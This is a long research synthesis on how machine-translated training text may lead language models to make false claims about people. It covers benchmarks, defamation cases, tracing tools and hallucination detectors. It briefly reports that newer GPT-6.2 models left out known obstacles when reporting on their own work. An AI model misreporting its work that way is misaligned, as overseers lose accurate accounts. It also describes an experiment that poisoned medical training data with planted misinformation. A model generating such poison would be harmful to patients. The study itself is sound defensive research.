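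Real models probably achieve better than 9.7% accuracy on questions about facts that appear in only one training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li included many varied biographies of some people, as the web does for celebrities, the model also got better at answering questions about people with only one biography. It seems to have learned from the celebrities' biographies to associate facts with names. Adding questions and answers to the pretraining data raised accuracy to 86.6% with one biography per person. The web contains many pages about celebrities and many questions with answers. However, the models in these experiments trained on each biography many times, whereas a model may train on an ordinary web page only once.

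*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) measures the effect of repetition more cleanly. The study added invented facts to ordinary pretraining text at controlled rates, in varied wordings, then tested models with multiple-choice questions. Without the added text, the models scored at chance. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. On such a curve, going from one exposure to ten helps about as much as going from ten to a hundred. The first few statements about an unknown person would therefore matter far more than the same number of additional statements about a celebrity.

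### Facts that stay in one language

The probability for Oskala in the worked example covers only English pages. The original Estonian article tells her story correctly, and a multilingual model may have been trained on it. Several studies from 2026 suggest that this article would do less to correct the English errors than another correct page in English would.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested transfer from English to Persian. One version of the model had no Persian training text about the people or things in the test, so its correct answers in Persian had to come from English text or from guessing. The model scored 39.9% on the facts the study classes as transferring and 24.4% on the others. The expected score without real knowledge was about 26%. Some of what the model knew in English was therefore available in Persian, but most was not.

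*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* also found that language models share knowledge poorly between languages. One version of its main experiments used invented people with common human names.

A language model seems to use more of the same parts to recall facts in two languages if they share a script. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) identified the parts of a network that a model used to recall a fact in one language, then disabled them and tested recall in another. Recall got worse, so the model was using some of the same parts for both languages. Disabling the parts identified in the tested language itself generally impaired recall much more. The overlap was larger for English with German or French than for English with Arabic or Chinese.

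Oskala's name is spelled the same in Estonian and English, which share an alphabet, so Estonian text about her could plausibly correct some of what the model learns from the false English translation. A Persian or Chinese article about someone would probably do less to correct a bad English translation. Weak sharing of facts between languages also has an advantage, because the false English version may have little effect on the model's answers in other languages. A user who asks about Oskala in Estonian could get the right answer even if the same model gives a wrong one in English.

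### Small doses of false medical text

Most experiments so far have used small models or invented facts. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false medical articles in the Pile, a widely used training set. They used a language model to write the articles and varied how much of the training text the articles replaced.

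The smallest dose was 0.001% of the training text, or "one million of 100 billion training tokens" in the paper's words, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. This was about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the answers contained incorrect information at this dose, but that number doesn't show how much the planted text contributed without the rate for an unaltered model. TechSpot also reports that the altered models produced more harmful content on medical subjects the planted articles did not cover.

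According to a summary in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the altered models did as well as before on ordinary language benchmarks. A developer who checks only benchmark averages could therefore miss false knowledge about a particular subject or person.

The dose sounds tiny because it is a share of the whole training set. For a single fact, the balance of true and false text on that subject probably matters more, as in the worked example. One mistranslated page of 500 tokens would make up only 0.0000005% of a 100-billion-token training set, or one two-thousandth of Alber and colleagues' smallest dose, but it could be the only English page about Oskala.

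Deliberate attacks also differ from translation errors in consistency. Alber and colleagues' articles all pushed misinformation on chosen subjects, which resembles the consistent errors in Krestnikov's experiments, while mistranslations of unrelated news stories make different false claims about different people. The medical experiment shows that a small amount of concentrated falsehood can measurably affect a model, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary translation errors lead to false answers.

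### Useful models from translated text

Two studies found that models trained on translated text do quite well, which suggests that such text doesn't teach them mainly errors. Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data*, compared small models trained on original web text with models trained on machine translations. For Hindi, they translated English web pages with a strong translation system. Across the study, models trained on translations did on average 3.56% worse on understanding tasks and 1.51% worse on writing tasks.

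They also tried filtering the translations. A very small model, trained only on original text, scored how predictable each translated document was, and the researchers discarded those that it found too surprising. In some cases they then trained the main model further on original text, equal to 10% of its training data. The results for Hindi are:

| Hindi training text | Average on understanding tasks | Biography writing |
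|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 77.60 | 52.16 |
| Translations, unfiltered | 74.26 | 50.14 |
| Translations, filtered | 76.63 | 49.88 |
| Translations, filtered, plus 10% original text | 77.52 | Not reported |

Filtering the translated text and adding a little original text almost closed the gap on understanding tasks. Biography writing did not recover, and it showed the largest loss from translated training text of the four Hindi writing tasks. This is only weak evidence that text about people suffers more than other text, because the score measures how closely the wording matches a reference biography. A model can lose points for a correct paraphrase and very few for getting a single name wrong. A filter that looks for surprising wording would also pass a fluent sentence that accuses the wrong person.

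Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*. They translated about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages selected for educational value, into nine languages. The resulting collection, TransWebEdu, has 1.7 trillion tokens, including the English originals. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on it.

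The model averaged 45.08 across ten languages on tests of reasoning and understanding. Gemma, with twice as many parameters, averaged 45.70, and Llama 3.2, which was trained on several times more text, averaged 42.20. The translated data helped most in languages with little native text. In Swahili the model scored 44.44 to Gemma's 40.18, and it also had the best score in Welsh.

The model did badly on language tests. On French grammar and vocabulary it averaged 65.13, the lowest of the models compared. It also came last, with 48.84, on a test of Indonesian cultural reasoning that native speakers had written from scratch. The researchers then trained it further on a mixture that included about 45 billion tokens of ordinary web text, less than 3% of the total. The French score rose to 74.79 and the Indonesian score to 57.61. Doshi and colleagues found a similar weakness in English. Their model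 trained on filtered translations from Hindi scored 34.03 on a test of grammatical judgment, compared with 40.26 for one trained on original English.

Many of the tests on which models trained on the translated data did well are adapted from English tests. A model trained on translated English may have an advantage on these because their subjects and ways of reasoning resemble those in its training text. The Indonesian test removed that advantage.

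Wang and colleagues used a translator that worked sentence by sentence, so it had to choose "he" or "she", or decide who a pronoun referred to, without seeing the previous sentence. To test whether this mattered, they had Mistral, a language model, translate longer passages into three of the languages, and trained another model on the result. Averaged over those languages and English, the model trained on sentence-by-sentence translations scored 46.65 and the one trained on Mistral's scored 47.16. Either the two methods make about equally many important errors, or these tests barely detect them. The tests consist of science questions and everyday reasoning, so swapping every treasurer and accountant in the training data would hardly change the scores.

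### A Yiddish model trained on cleaner text

Katz and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained Llama 3.1 8B further on the Yiddish collection they had built as an alternative to mC4. This training used about 5.7 billion tokens, 92% of them Yiddish and the rest English.

The resulting model averaged 62.6 over 14 evaluations, compared with 56.8 for the original Llama and 57.0 for the next-best model, Gemma 2 9B. It improved most at translating into Yiddish. Its COMET score was 75.3, compared with 59.6 for Llama, on sentences from a newspaper and a journal with both Yiddish and English versions.

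Its Yiddish was also more natural. Words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin made up 6.2% of the content words in the human translations, 4.7% in the new model's, and 1.6% in Llama's. Llama often used a Germanic word instead, or rephrased the sentence without the Hebrew one. The new model also found the dictionary form of 50.8% of a group of often irregular participles, compared with 5.1% for Llama.

Three of the evaluations tested whether a model could find names in a text and sort them into types such as people and places, not whether it knew what the named people did. The new model scored 41.3 on Holocaust-related documents, compared with Llama's 34.2, and 57.6 on historical newspapers, compared with Llama's 51.9. On Wikipedia text it scored 59.7, slightly better than Llama but behind Gemma 2.

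The new model scored lower than Qwen3 8B on two tests machine-translated into Yiddish: 62.9 to 75.2 at recognizing paraphrases and 47.1 to 50.3 on everyday reasoning. These tests may favor the kind of translated Yiddish that the new model had learned to avoid, though Qwen3 may also reason better.

### What the comparisons mix together

The Yiddish results seem to contradict those of Doshi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, but each comparison changes more than one thing. The Yiddish model was trained on cleaner text than Llama and on far more Yiddish. Katz and colleagues did not train a second model on the same amount of text from mC4, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing translations and spam. Most of the new text came from books, which differ from web pages in other ways too.

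Doshi and colleagues controlled the amount of text, but their original Hindi came from Hindi websites and their translated Hindi came from English ones, so the two sets covered different subjects. Some of the difference in scores may come from the subjects rather than the translation. The models had at most 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings, so the result might not hold for larger models.

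Wang and colleagues compared their model with others trained on different data and for different lengths of time. Its good results may be due more to the choice of educational pages than to the translation, and they had no matching model trained on equally well-chosen native text. The ordinary web text that improved the French score was native, but it also covered more subjects than the educational pages.

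The source text differs even more in quality. Doshi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues chose their English sources, used a known neural translator and kept whole documents together. Much of the translated web, by contrast, is mass-produced filler, some of it translated by much older software. A builder can reasonably conclude that carefully chosen translations are better than almost no text in a language, but that doesn't justify keeping the gambling pages in the Yiddish part of mC4.

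Translated text can therefore improve a model overall while making it less reliable about some of the people named in that text. A Swahili model might learn science and reasoning from a million translated pages and also learn a false accusation from one of them.

### No experiment isolates errors about people

No known experiment has trained a model on translated text with errors about people and then measured how many of those errors the model repeats. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) is partly similar. Its training data consists of biographies of 2,000 invented people, 1,000 of whom also have a second biography that contradicts the first about their university or employer. The researchers excluded names that appeared in GPT-2's training data, so that the model would start with no information about them. But they wrote the contradictions deliberately, to study how a network stores conflicting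 facts, and did not use translation.

A direct test would start with news reports about invented people in a language such as Estonian. Researchers could translate the reports once with careful human checking and once with ordinary software, then add each set to the training data of one of two otherwise identical models. They would ask both models who reported whom and who faced which accusation. If the model trained on the software translations made more mistakes, and those mistakes matched the ones in the translations, the translations would be the cause. Researchers could also vary the number of correct English pages about each person to see how many it takes to outweigh a bad translation.

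## How often do models say false things about real people, and is translation to blame?

On a current test of difficult facts, two of the best models get about 5% and 22% of the questions wrong. The gap depends largely on how readily each one declines to answer. No test this recent covers only facts about people. The best-known false accusations by AI systems have likelier explanations than a bad translation.

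### OpenAI's test of facts about people

OpenAI's internal test PersonQA consists of questions and publicly available facts about people. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* (April 2025) reports each model's accuracy and its hallucination rate, which is how often it made something up. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI did not seem to have shared any further details. Outsiders therefore can't tell how famous the people are, or whether a false criminal record counts for more than a wrong birth year.

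The first two columns below are OpenAI's scores. The other two are calculated from them, assuming both scores are shares of all questions. That seems likely, because o1's scores add up to only 63%, and the other 37% would be questions it declined to answer.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither | Share of its answers that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
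| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The newer o3 got more questions right than o1 but gave twice as many false answers. According to Techzine, OpenAI explained that o3 makes more assertions in general, so more of them are right and more are wrong. OpenAI did not know why. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, had a hallucination rate of 19%. That August, OpenAI reported rates of 49% and 53% for its two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

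These scores are now old, and OpenAI's recent hallucination tests measure something else. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, then checked whether the new model made any error in the same situation and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. OpenAI warns that the error rates in this test are much higher than in ordinary use because it chose conversations especially prone to hallucination. The October update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists only this test under hallucinations.

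The user-flagged test is a poor substitute for PersonQA because it doesn't separate people from other subjects and includes only errors that somebody noticed. A user who reads that an unknown accountant was suspected of theft has little reason to flag the answer. The test also somewhat favors new models, since its conversations come from failures of older ones, and a new model with different weaknesses would avoid many of those errors. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

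OpenAI published a card for the next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, on November 17, 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists highlights from the card, but they include no error rate for facts about people. They do include a different honesty problem. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

### Counting wrong answers and missing answers separately

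A test that scores only correct answers rewards guessing over saying "I don't know", because a guess is sometimes right. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that also penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. The model has no web search and is told to answer only if it is confident.

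A second model then sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in certain units, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while an answer that expresses uncertainty and gives no number counts as an abstention. With c, p, i and a as the numbers of answers in these four groups, the two main scores are

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

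hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question gets 0. In November 2025, such a model would have ranked fourth, because only three of 36 models scored above zero.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. The rest of those questions got partial answers or abstentions. GPT-5 answered 39% of all questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to 81% of the other 61%, or about 49% of all questions.

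The same arithmetic works for the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which came out in October 2026. These are shares of all questions, calculated from the published scores and rounded:

| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
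| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Models have improved a lot in a year, probably by more than the table shows, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the current list, but it gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the highest net score. Gemini is safer for a person whose reputation is at stake, though a user who wants as many correct answers as possible might still prefer Fable.

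A low hallucination rate alone doesn't prove that a model knows much. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* list, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that knows little can reach such a rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer.

These numbers don't measure how often models make false claims about people. The questions come from authoritative professional and academic sources and have short, exact answers, and few users start by telling a chatbot to abstain when unsure. Many chatbots can also search the web, which the test doesn't allow. The results do show that how often a model is wrong depends on how readily it guesses as well as on what it has learned, and this is probably also true of questions about people.

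### Less famous people and other languages

The clearest results on how fame and language affect accuracy come from older studies. In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues had models write biographies, split them into single claims and checked each one against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only 58% of ChatGPT's claims, and the models were less accurate about people who appeared less often in the data. The sample included only people with Wikipedia pages.

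Shafayat, Kim and colleagues extended the method to other languages in *Multi-FAct* (2024), using biographies of national leaders. The English biographies were the most accurate, and the models got more facts right about Western leaders than about others. But the researchers translated the non-English biographies into English before checking them, so some of the apparent errors may come from the translation rather than the models.

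Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so their percentages are weak evidence about today's chatbots. The direction of their results does agree with Kandpal and colleagues' experiments on rare facts.

### What journalists found in AI answers about the news

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news, in 14 languages.

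The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was sourcing, with missing, misleading or incorrect attribution among the serious faults in 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies appeared in 20%, and some answers had both kinds of problem. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. Some assistants named Francis as the current pope after his death in April 2025, an error that outdated information alone could explain.

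A smaller BBC study, published in February 2025, is more useful on quotations. It found that 13% of the quotes that assistants credited to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the cited article. The articles and the answers were both in English, so translation is an unlikely cause.

The EBU study's main figures don't show whether translation makes this worse. An assistant that answers in Finnish may draw on English reports, but the figures don't separate answers that relied on foreign-language sources from those that didn't. They also count faulty answers rather than false claims about people, and an answer can be counted as faulty for a missing source even if it is true. The assistants have changed considerably since the journalists tested them in spring 2025.

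### Three false accusations

Martin Bernklau is a German journalist who reported on trials around Tübingen for years. In August 2024 he asked Microsoft's Copilot about himself, and it described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a swindler who preyed on the bereaved. These resembled crimes he had covered. The most likely explanation is that Copilot attributed the crimes to him because his byline was on the articles.

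Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but prosecutors in Tübingen declined to pursue it because no real person had made the statements. The broadcaster SWR reported that the answers disappeared after Bavaria's data protection authority contacted Microsoft, but returned within days. The case did not settle whether a civil court would hold Microsoft responsible.

This error resembles the one in the invented story of Maret Oskala, who reported a crime and became the suspect. But Bernklau wrote in German for German newspapers, so a model could have made the mistake directly from his original articles.

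Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The privacy organization noyb, which took up his case, searched newspaper archives in case ChatGPT had confused him with someone else, but found no explanation. When asked about his brother, ChatGPT also produced several different false stories. That variation suggests guessing, since a model that had learned one false report would more likely repeat it.

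In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority, asking it to fine OpenAI and order the company to delete the false output and adjust its model. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the model. The authority had not announced a decision by late 2025.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google for defamation in March 2025. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, had included a claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. There was no such lawsuit, and the pages cited in the summary did not report one. Wolf River says customers canceled contracts because of the claim.

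The attorney general had sued other companies in the solar business, so the software may have attached the wrong name to a real lawsuit. If so, the error came from the summary, not the training data. As of November 2025, no court had ruled on whether Google was liable. In an earlier American case, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 after ChatGPT falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement. The journalist who received that answer did not believe it, whereas Wolf River says it lost customers.

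### The duty of accuracy in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Norway also applies, requires organizations that process personal data to keep it accurate. They must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for the purpose they use it for, without delay. People can demand a correction, and the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. OpenAI and its competitors warn users that chatbots make mistakes, but a task force of European data protection authorities concluded in 2024 that such a warning does not satisfy the accuracy requirement. It is less clear what a company must correct. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't itself store personal data, which would limit the duty mainly to the model's inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection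 Board was more cautious that December, saying the question should be assessed case by case. The GDPR protects living individuals, so Holmen can rely on it, but Wolf River can't because it is a company.

### Matching an answer to the training text

To show that a translation caused a false answer, an investigator would first have to find the translated page in the model's training data. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in April 2025, can run this search on the institute's own OLMo models, whose training data is public and runs to trillions of tokens.

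The tool first finds the longest runs of words in an answer that also occur, word for word, in the training text. This takes seconds because the tool uses an index that lists every position in the text in alphabetical order. It then keeps only the long runs of uncommon words, since phrases like "according to the police" would match too many pages. Finally, it retrieves up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by how closely they resemble the whole conversation.

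If an OLMo model generated the sentence "The club treasurer reported accountant Maret Oskala to the police for theft" and the tool found that exact sentence on an English news page, the match would be a strong lead because the name is rare and the sentence is long. A match on "to the police for theft" alone would be almost useless as a lead.

Even the full match would not prove that the page caused the answer. The model might have produced the same sentence without it, by guessing or by drawing on another page with different wording. The developers of OLMoTrace warn against treating a retrieved document as the cause of an answer. The most direct test would be to remove the page from the training data, retrain the model and see whether the accusation disappears, but retraining a large model is extremely expensive.

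Influence functions offer an approximation that takes less computation. They estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a particular document carried slightly more weight in training. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that, in the larger models, a document could influence an answer in another language. An exact-match search would miss such a document, because Estonian text doesn't match English text word for word. A search that finds nothing therefore doesn't rule out a training document as the cause.

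To blame translation, the investigator would also have to confirm that the page is a translation, find the original, and show that the two differ on the point the model got wrong. If the Estonian article made the same false accusation, the translation would be accurate and the newspaper would be at fault.

### No known case leads back to a translated page

None of the three accusations has been traced this far. Outsiders can't search the training data behind Copilot, ChatGPT or Google's summaries as they can OLMo's. The known facts suggest other causes: a confusion between author and offender for Bernklau, an invention for Holmen and a faulty summary for Wolf River. The error rates don't help either, because neither PersonQA nor AA-Omniscience records why an answer was wrong.

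The known cases are weak evidence that translation is harmless, because they are a skewed sample. Bernklau and Holmen both asked a chatbot about themselves, and Wolf River's customers told the company what they had read. Someone whose story reached English only through a bad translation may not read English, and may never see a chatbot's answers about them. Even if they saw a false answer, they would have no reason to suspect an old translated page, and with most commercial models they would have no way to look for one.

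## Can a model tell when it does not know a person?

Sometimes it can. Language models contain signals that separate names they have learned facts about from names they haven't, and their answers about an unfamiliar person tend to change when someone repeats the question. Either the internal signals or the changing answers can expose a guess, but both help much less when a model has learned a false claim well, as it might from several copies of a mistranslated story.

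### Directions for known and unknown names

Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A direction is a pattern in those numbers whose strength a program can measure. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for directions that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

The researchers first tested which names were familiar to two of Google's Gemma 2 models, which have about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had each model complete facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

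They then analyzed the activations at each name's last token with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. Each entry corresponds to one direction, and people can often work out what it responds to. The researchers scored each entry by how differently it behaved on the two groups:

separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

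For the unknown direction, the researchers reversed the subtraction. Some directions might respond only to basketball players, so they scored each direction separately on players, films, cities and songs, and chose the directions whose lowest score across the four categories was highest.

In the smaller model, the known direction responds to "Michael Jordan" and the unknown direction to "Michael Joordan". A name garbled by translation software may therefore register as unknown. If a model's training text about someone contained only the garbled spelling, a question with the correct spelling could activate the unknown direction, and the model might decline to answer rather than defame the person.

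To test whether the directions influence answers, the researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown direction by adding it to the activations, the model declined to answer nearly all of the questions. When they removed that direction from the model's weights, it declined far fewer. Strengthening the known direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to make up an answer about "Wilson Brown", a basketball player who doesn't exist, when the unaltered model had declined the question. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

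The attention mechanism that fetches facts about a name is part of the explanation. It gives more weight to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the unknown direction reduces that weight even for a famous name. The signal therefore affects whether the model retrieves the facts, as well as whether it declines to answer.

Asking a model directly whether it knows someone works less well. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names.

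They also looked for a direction that predicts whether an answer will be wrong, rather than whether the name is familiar. The usual score for such detectors is AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best direction in an older Gemma chat model scored 0.73. It also responds to ordinary text about missing information, such as a police report that doesn't disclose a victim's condition. The analysis left out the basketball players because the model declined almost every question about them, so the 0.73 doesn't cover people.

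### Andrej Karpathy and the wrong paper

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how groups of features, which are similar to the directions above, strengthen or suppress one another as the model answers. One group promotes replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot find a definitive record". These "can't answer" features appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further.

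A familiar name switches off this default of declining to answer. When researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, it answered that it had no record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball", because features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

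The researchers then asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Some of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the refusal. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to activate these features, but the model had no reliable answer and gave a plausible paper from the right field. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study.

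This suggests that a moderately well-known person could be more at risk of misattribution than an unknown one. Martin Bernklau, the court reporter whom Copilot described as a criminal, had a byline on many articles, so his name may have been familiar enough for the model not to refuse, though nobody outside Microsoft can check that. A shared name could have the same effect, since a model that has learned a lot about one Zhang Wei might confidently answer a question about another.

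The account of Claude's refusals is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they traced the features in a simplified copy of the model before testing them in the real one. They often had to change the features by large amounts to get an effect. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. But two groups using different models and methods both turned refusals into made-up answers by strengthening a familiarity signal, which is good evidence that such signals matter.

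*HalluSAE* (2026) links some sparse-autoencoder features to answers that replace one entity with another, and other features to answers that change a number. A detector for replaced entities would be more useful against misattribution than a test of familiarity, because the wrong name can also be familiar to the model.

The Gemma and Claude examples above are all in English. Models transfer facts poorly between languages, so a name could be familiar to a model in Estonian text but not in English, or the reverse.

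### Asking the same question ten times

Users can't normally see a commercial model's activations, but they can ask it the same question more than once. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) base a measurement on this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method collects several answers to one question (ten in the main tests) and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers go in the same group if a second language model judges that each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about France's capital.

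If P(c) is the probability of meaning c, then

semantic entropy = −[P(c₁) × ln P(c₁) + P(c₂) × ln P(c₂) + …]

In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of answers in that group. The result is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread over more meanings. With ten answers, the maximum is 2.30.

Suppose a user asks ten times how Maret Oskala, the accountant in the invented example, came to police attention. These are some possible results:

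| What the model learned in training | Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Oskala | 4 fraud, 3 a car accident, 2 a burglary at her home, 1 a protest | 1.28 |
| Both versions, mostly the false one | 8 the treasurer reported her, 2 she reported the treasurer | 0.50 |
| Both versions, mostly the true one | 2 the treasurer reported her, 8 she reported the treasurer | 0.50 |
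| Only the false version | 10 the treasurer reported her | 0 |
| Only the true version | 10 she reported the treasurer | 0 |

The method is best suited to the first row because the guesses there disagree. In the middle rows, it can show that the model has learned conflicting stories, but the score is the same whichever story is in the majority. The last two rows also have identical scores, although the answers are all false in one and all true in the other.

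Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Measuring variation in the exact wording scored 0.69, and asking the model to judge whether its answer was true scored 0.70.

The researchers also tested the method on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 individuals who had Wikipedia pages but little other biographical text online. A program split the biographies into 150 claims, and a language model wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The test is close to the problem of false claims about little-known people, but 21 biographies are a small sample.

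The grouping can also go wrong. One model sometimes gave a broadcaster's launch date as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", and the method flagged the answer as doubtful because the two were not equivalent. Different levels of detail about a person's career could cause the same false alarm.

ChatGPT produced several different false stories about Arve Hjalmar Holmen's brother. Asking the same question repeatedly can catch this kind of error because the answers differ, but a user who asks only once sees a single confident story.

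### Marking doubtful names as the model writes

Repeating every question takes a lot of time and computation, especially for a long answer full of names. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built detectors that use the model's activations while it writes to estimate the probability that each token belongs to an invented name, date or citation (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*).

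To train them, the researchers had several models write long answers, including biographies and legal texts. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and similar item and labeled it supported or not. These labels contain errors. A person checked 50 labels and agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test with planted errors, the labeling caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

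The simplest detector, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations and leaves the model unchanged. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also adds small trainable adjustments to the model's layers. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Method | AUROC, long answers | Invented items caught at a 10% false-alarm rate, long answers | AUROC, short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adapted for long answers | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
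| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

Suppose a biography contains 100 names, dates and other details, ten of them invented. At the setting in the table, the LoRA probe would catch about seven of the ten but also flag nine of the 90 correct details, so fewer than half of its flags would be right. The probe could still help an editor decide what to check first, but it is too unreliable to delete claims automatically.

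Obeso and colleagues also had the system stop and say "I don't know" whenever a token looked too doubtful. On a set of difficult factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping early made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing false answers meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

The detectors look for invented items, but many errors from mistranslation consist of a false relationship between real ones. In the false report about Oskala, the treasurer, the accountant and the police all exist, so a detector of doubtful names may have nothing to mark. The labeling sometimes covered whole phrases in such cases, but the researchers still name false relationships as a central limitation.

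Training labels from a web search could also be wrong. If the search had found the mistranslated report about Oskala, the accusation would probably have been labeled as supported. The detector would then have learned from a false label, and if the test labels came from the same search, its test scores could not have revealed the mistake.

### When a false claim looks like knowledge

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, and note that it doesn't suit consistent errors learned from training data. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) uses the term "stubborn hallucinations" for errors that a model repeats with confidence, and argues that checks on a model's activations usually miss them too.

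Experiments on errors about familiar subjects support this. A model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names so often appear together. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. This let them separate errors like the Obama example, which depend heavily on what the model has learned about the subject, from guesses that hardly depend on the subject.

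For Llama 3 8B, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on the guesses but only 0.69 on the errors tied to the subject. The probability the model gave its answer scored 0.86 on the guesses and 0.49, no better than chance, on the errors tied to the subject. Checking whether repeated answers agreed also worked poorly on those errors. Some of the difference follows from how the researchers sorted the errors, because they classed an error as tied to the subject if it relied on the name as much as correct answers do. But when they altered other parts of the network, these errors still resembled correct recall.

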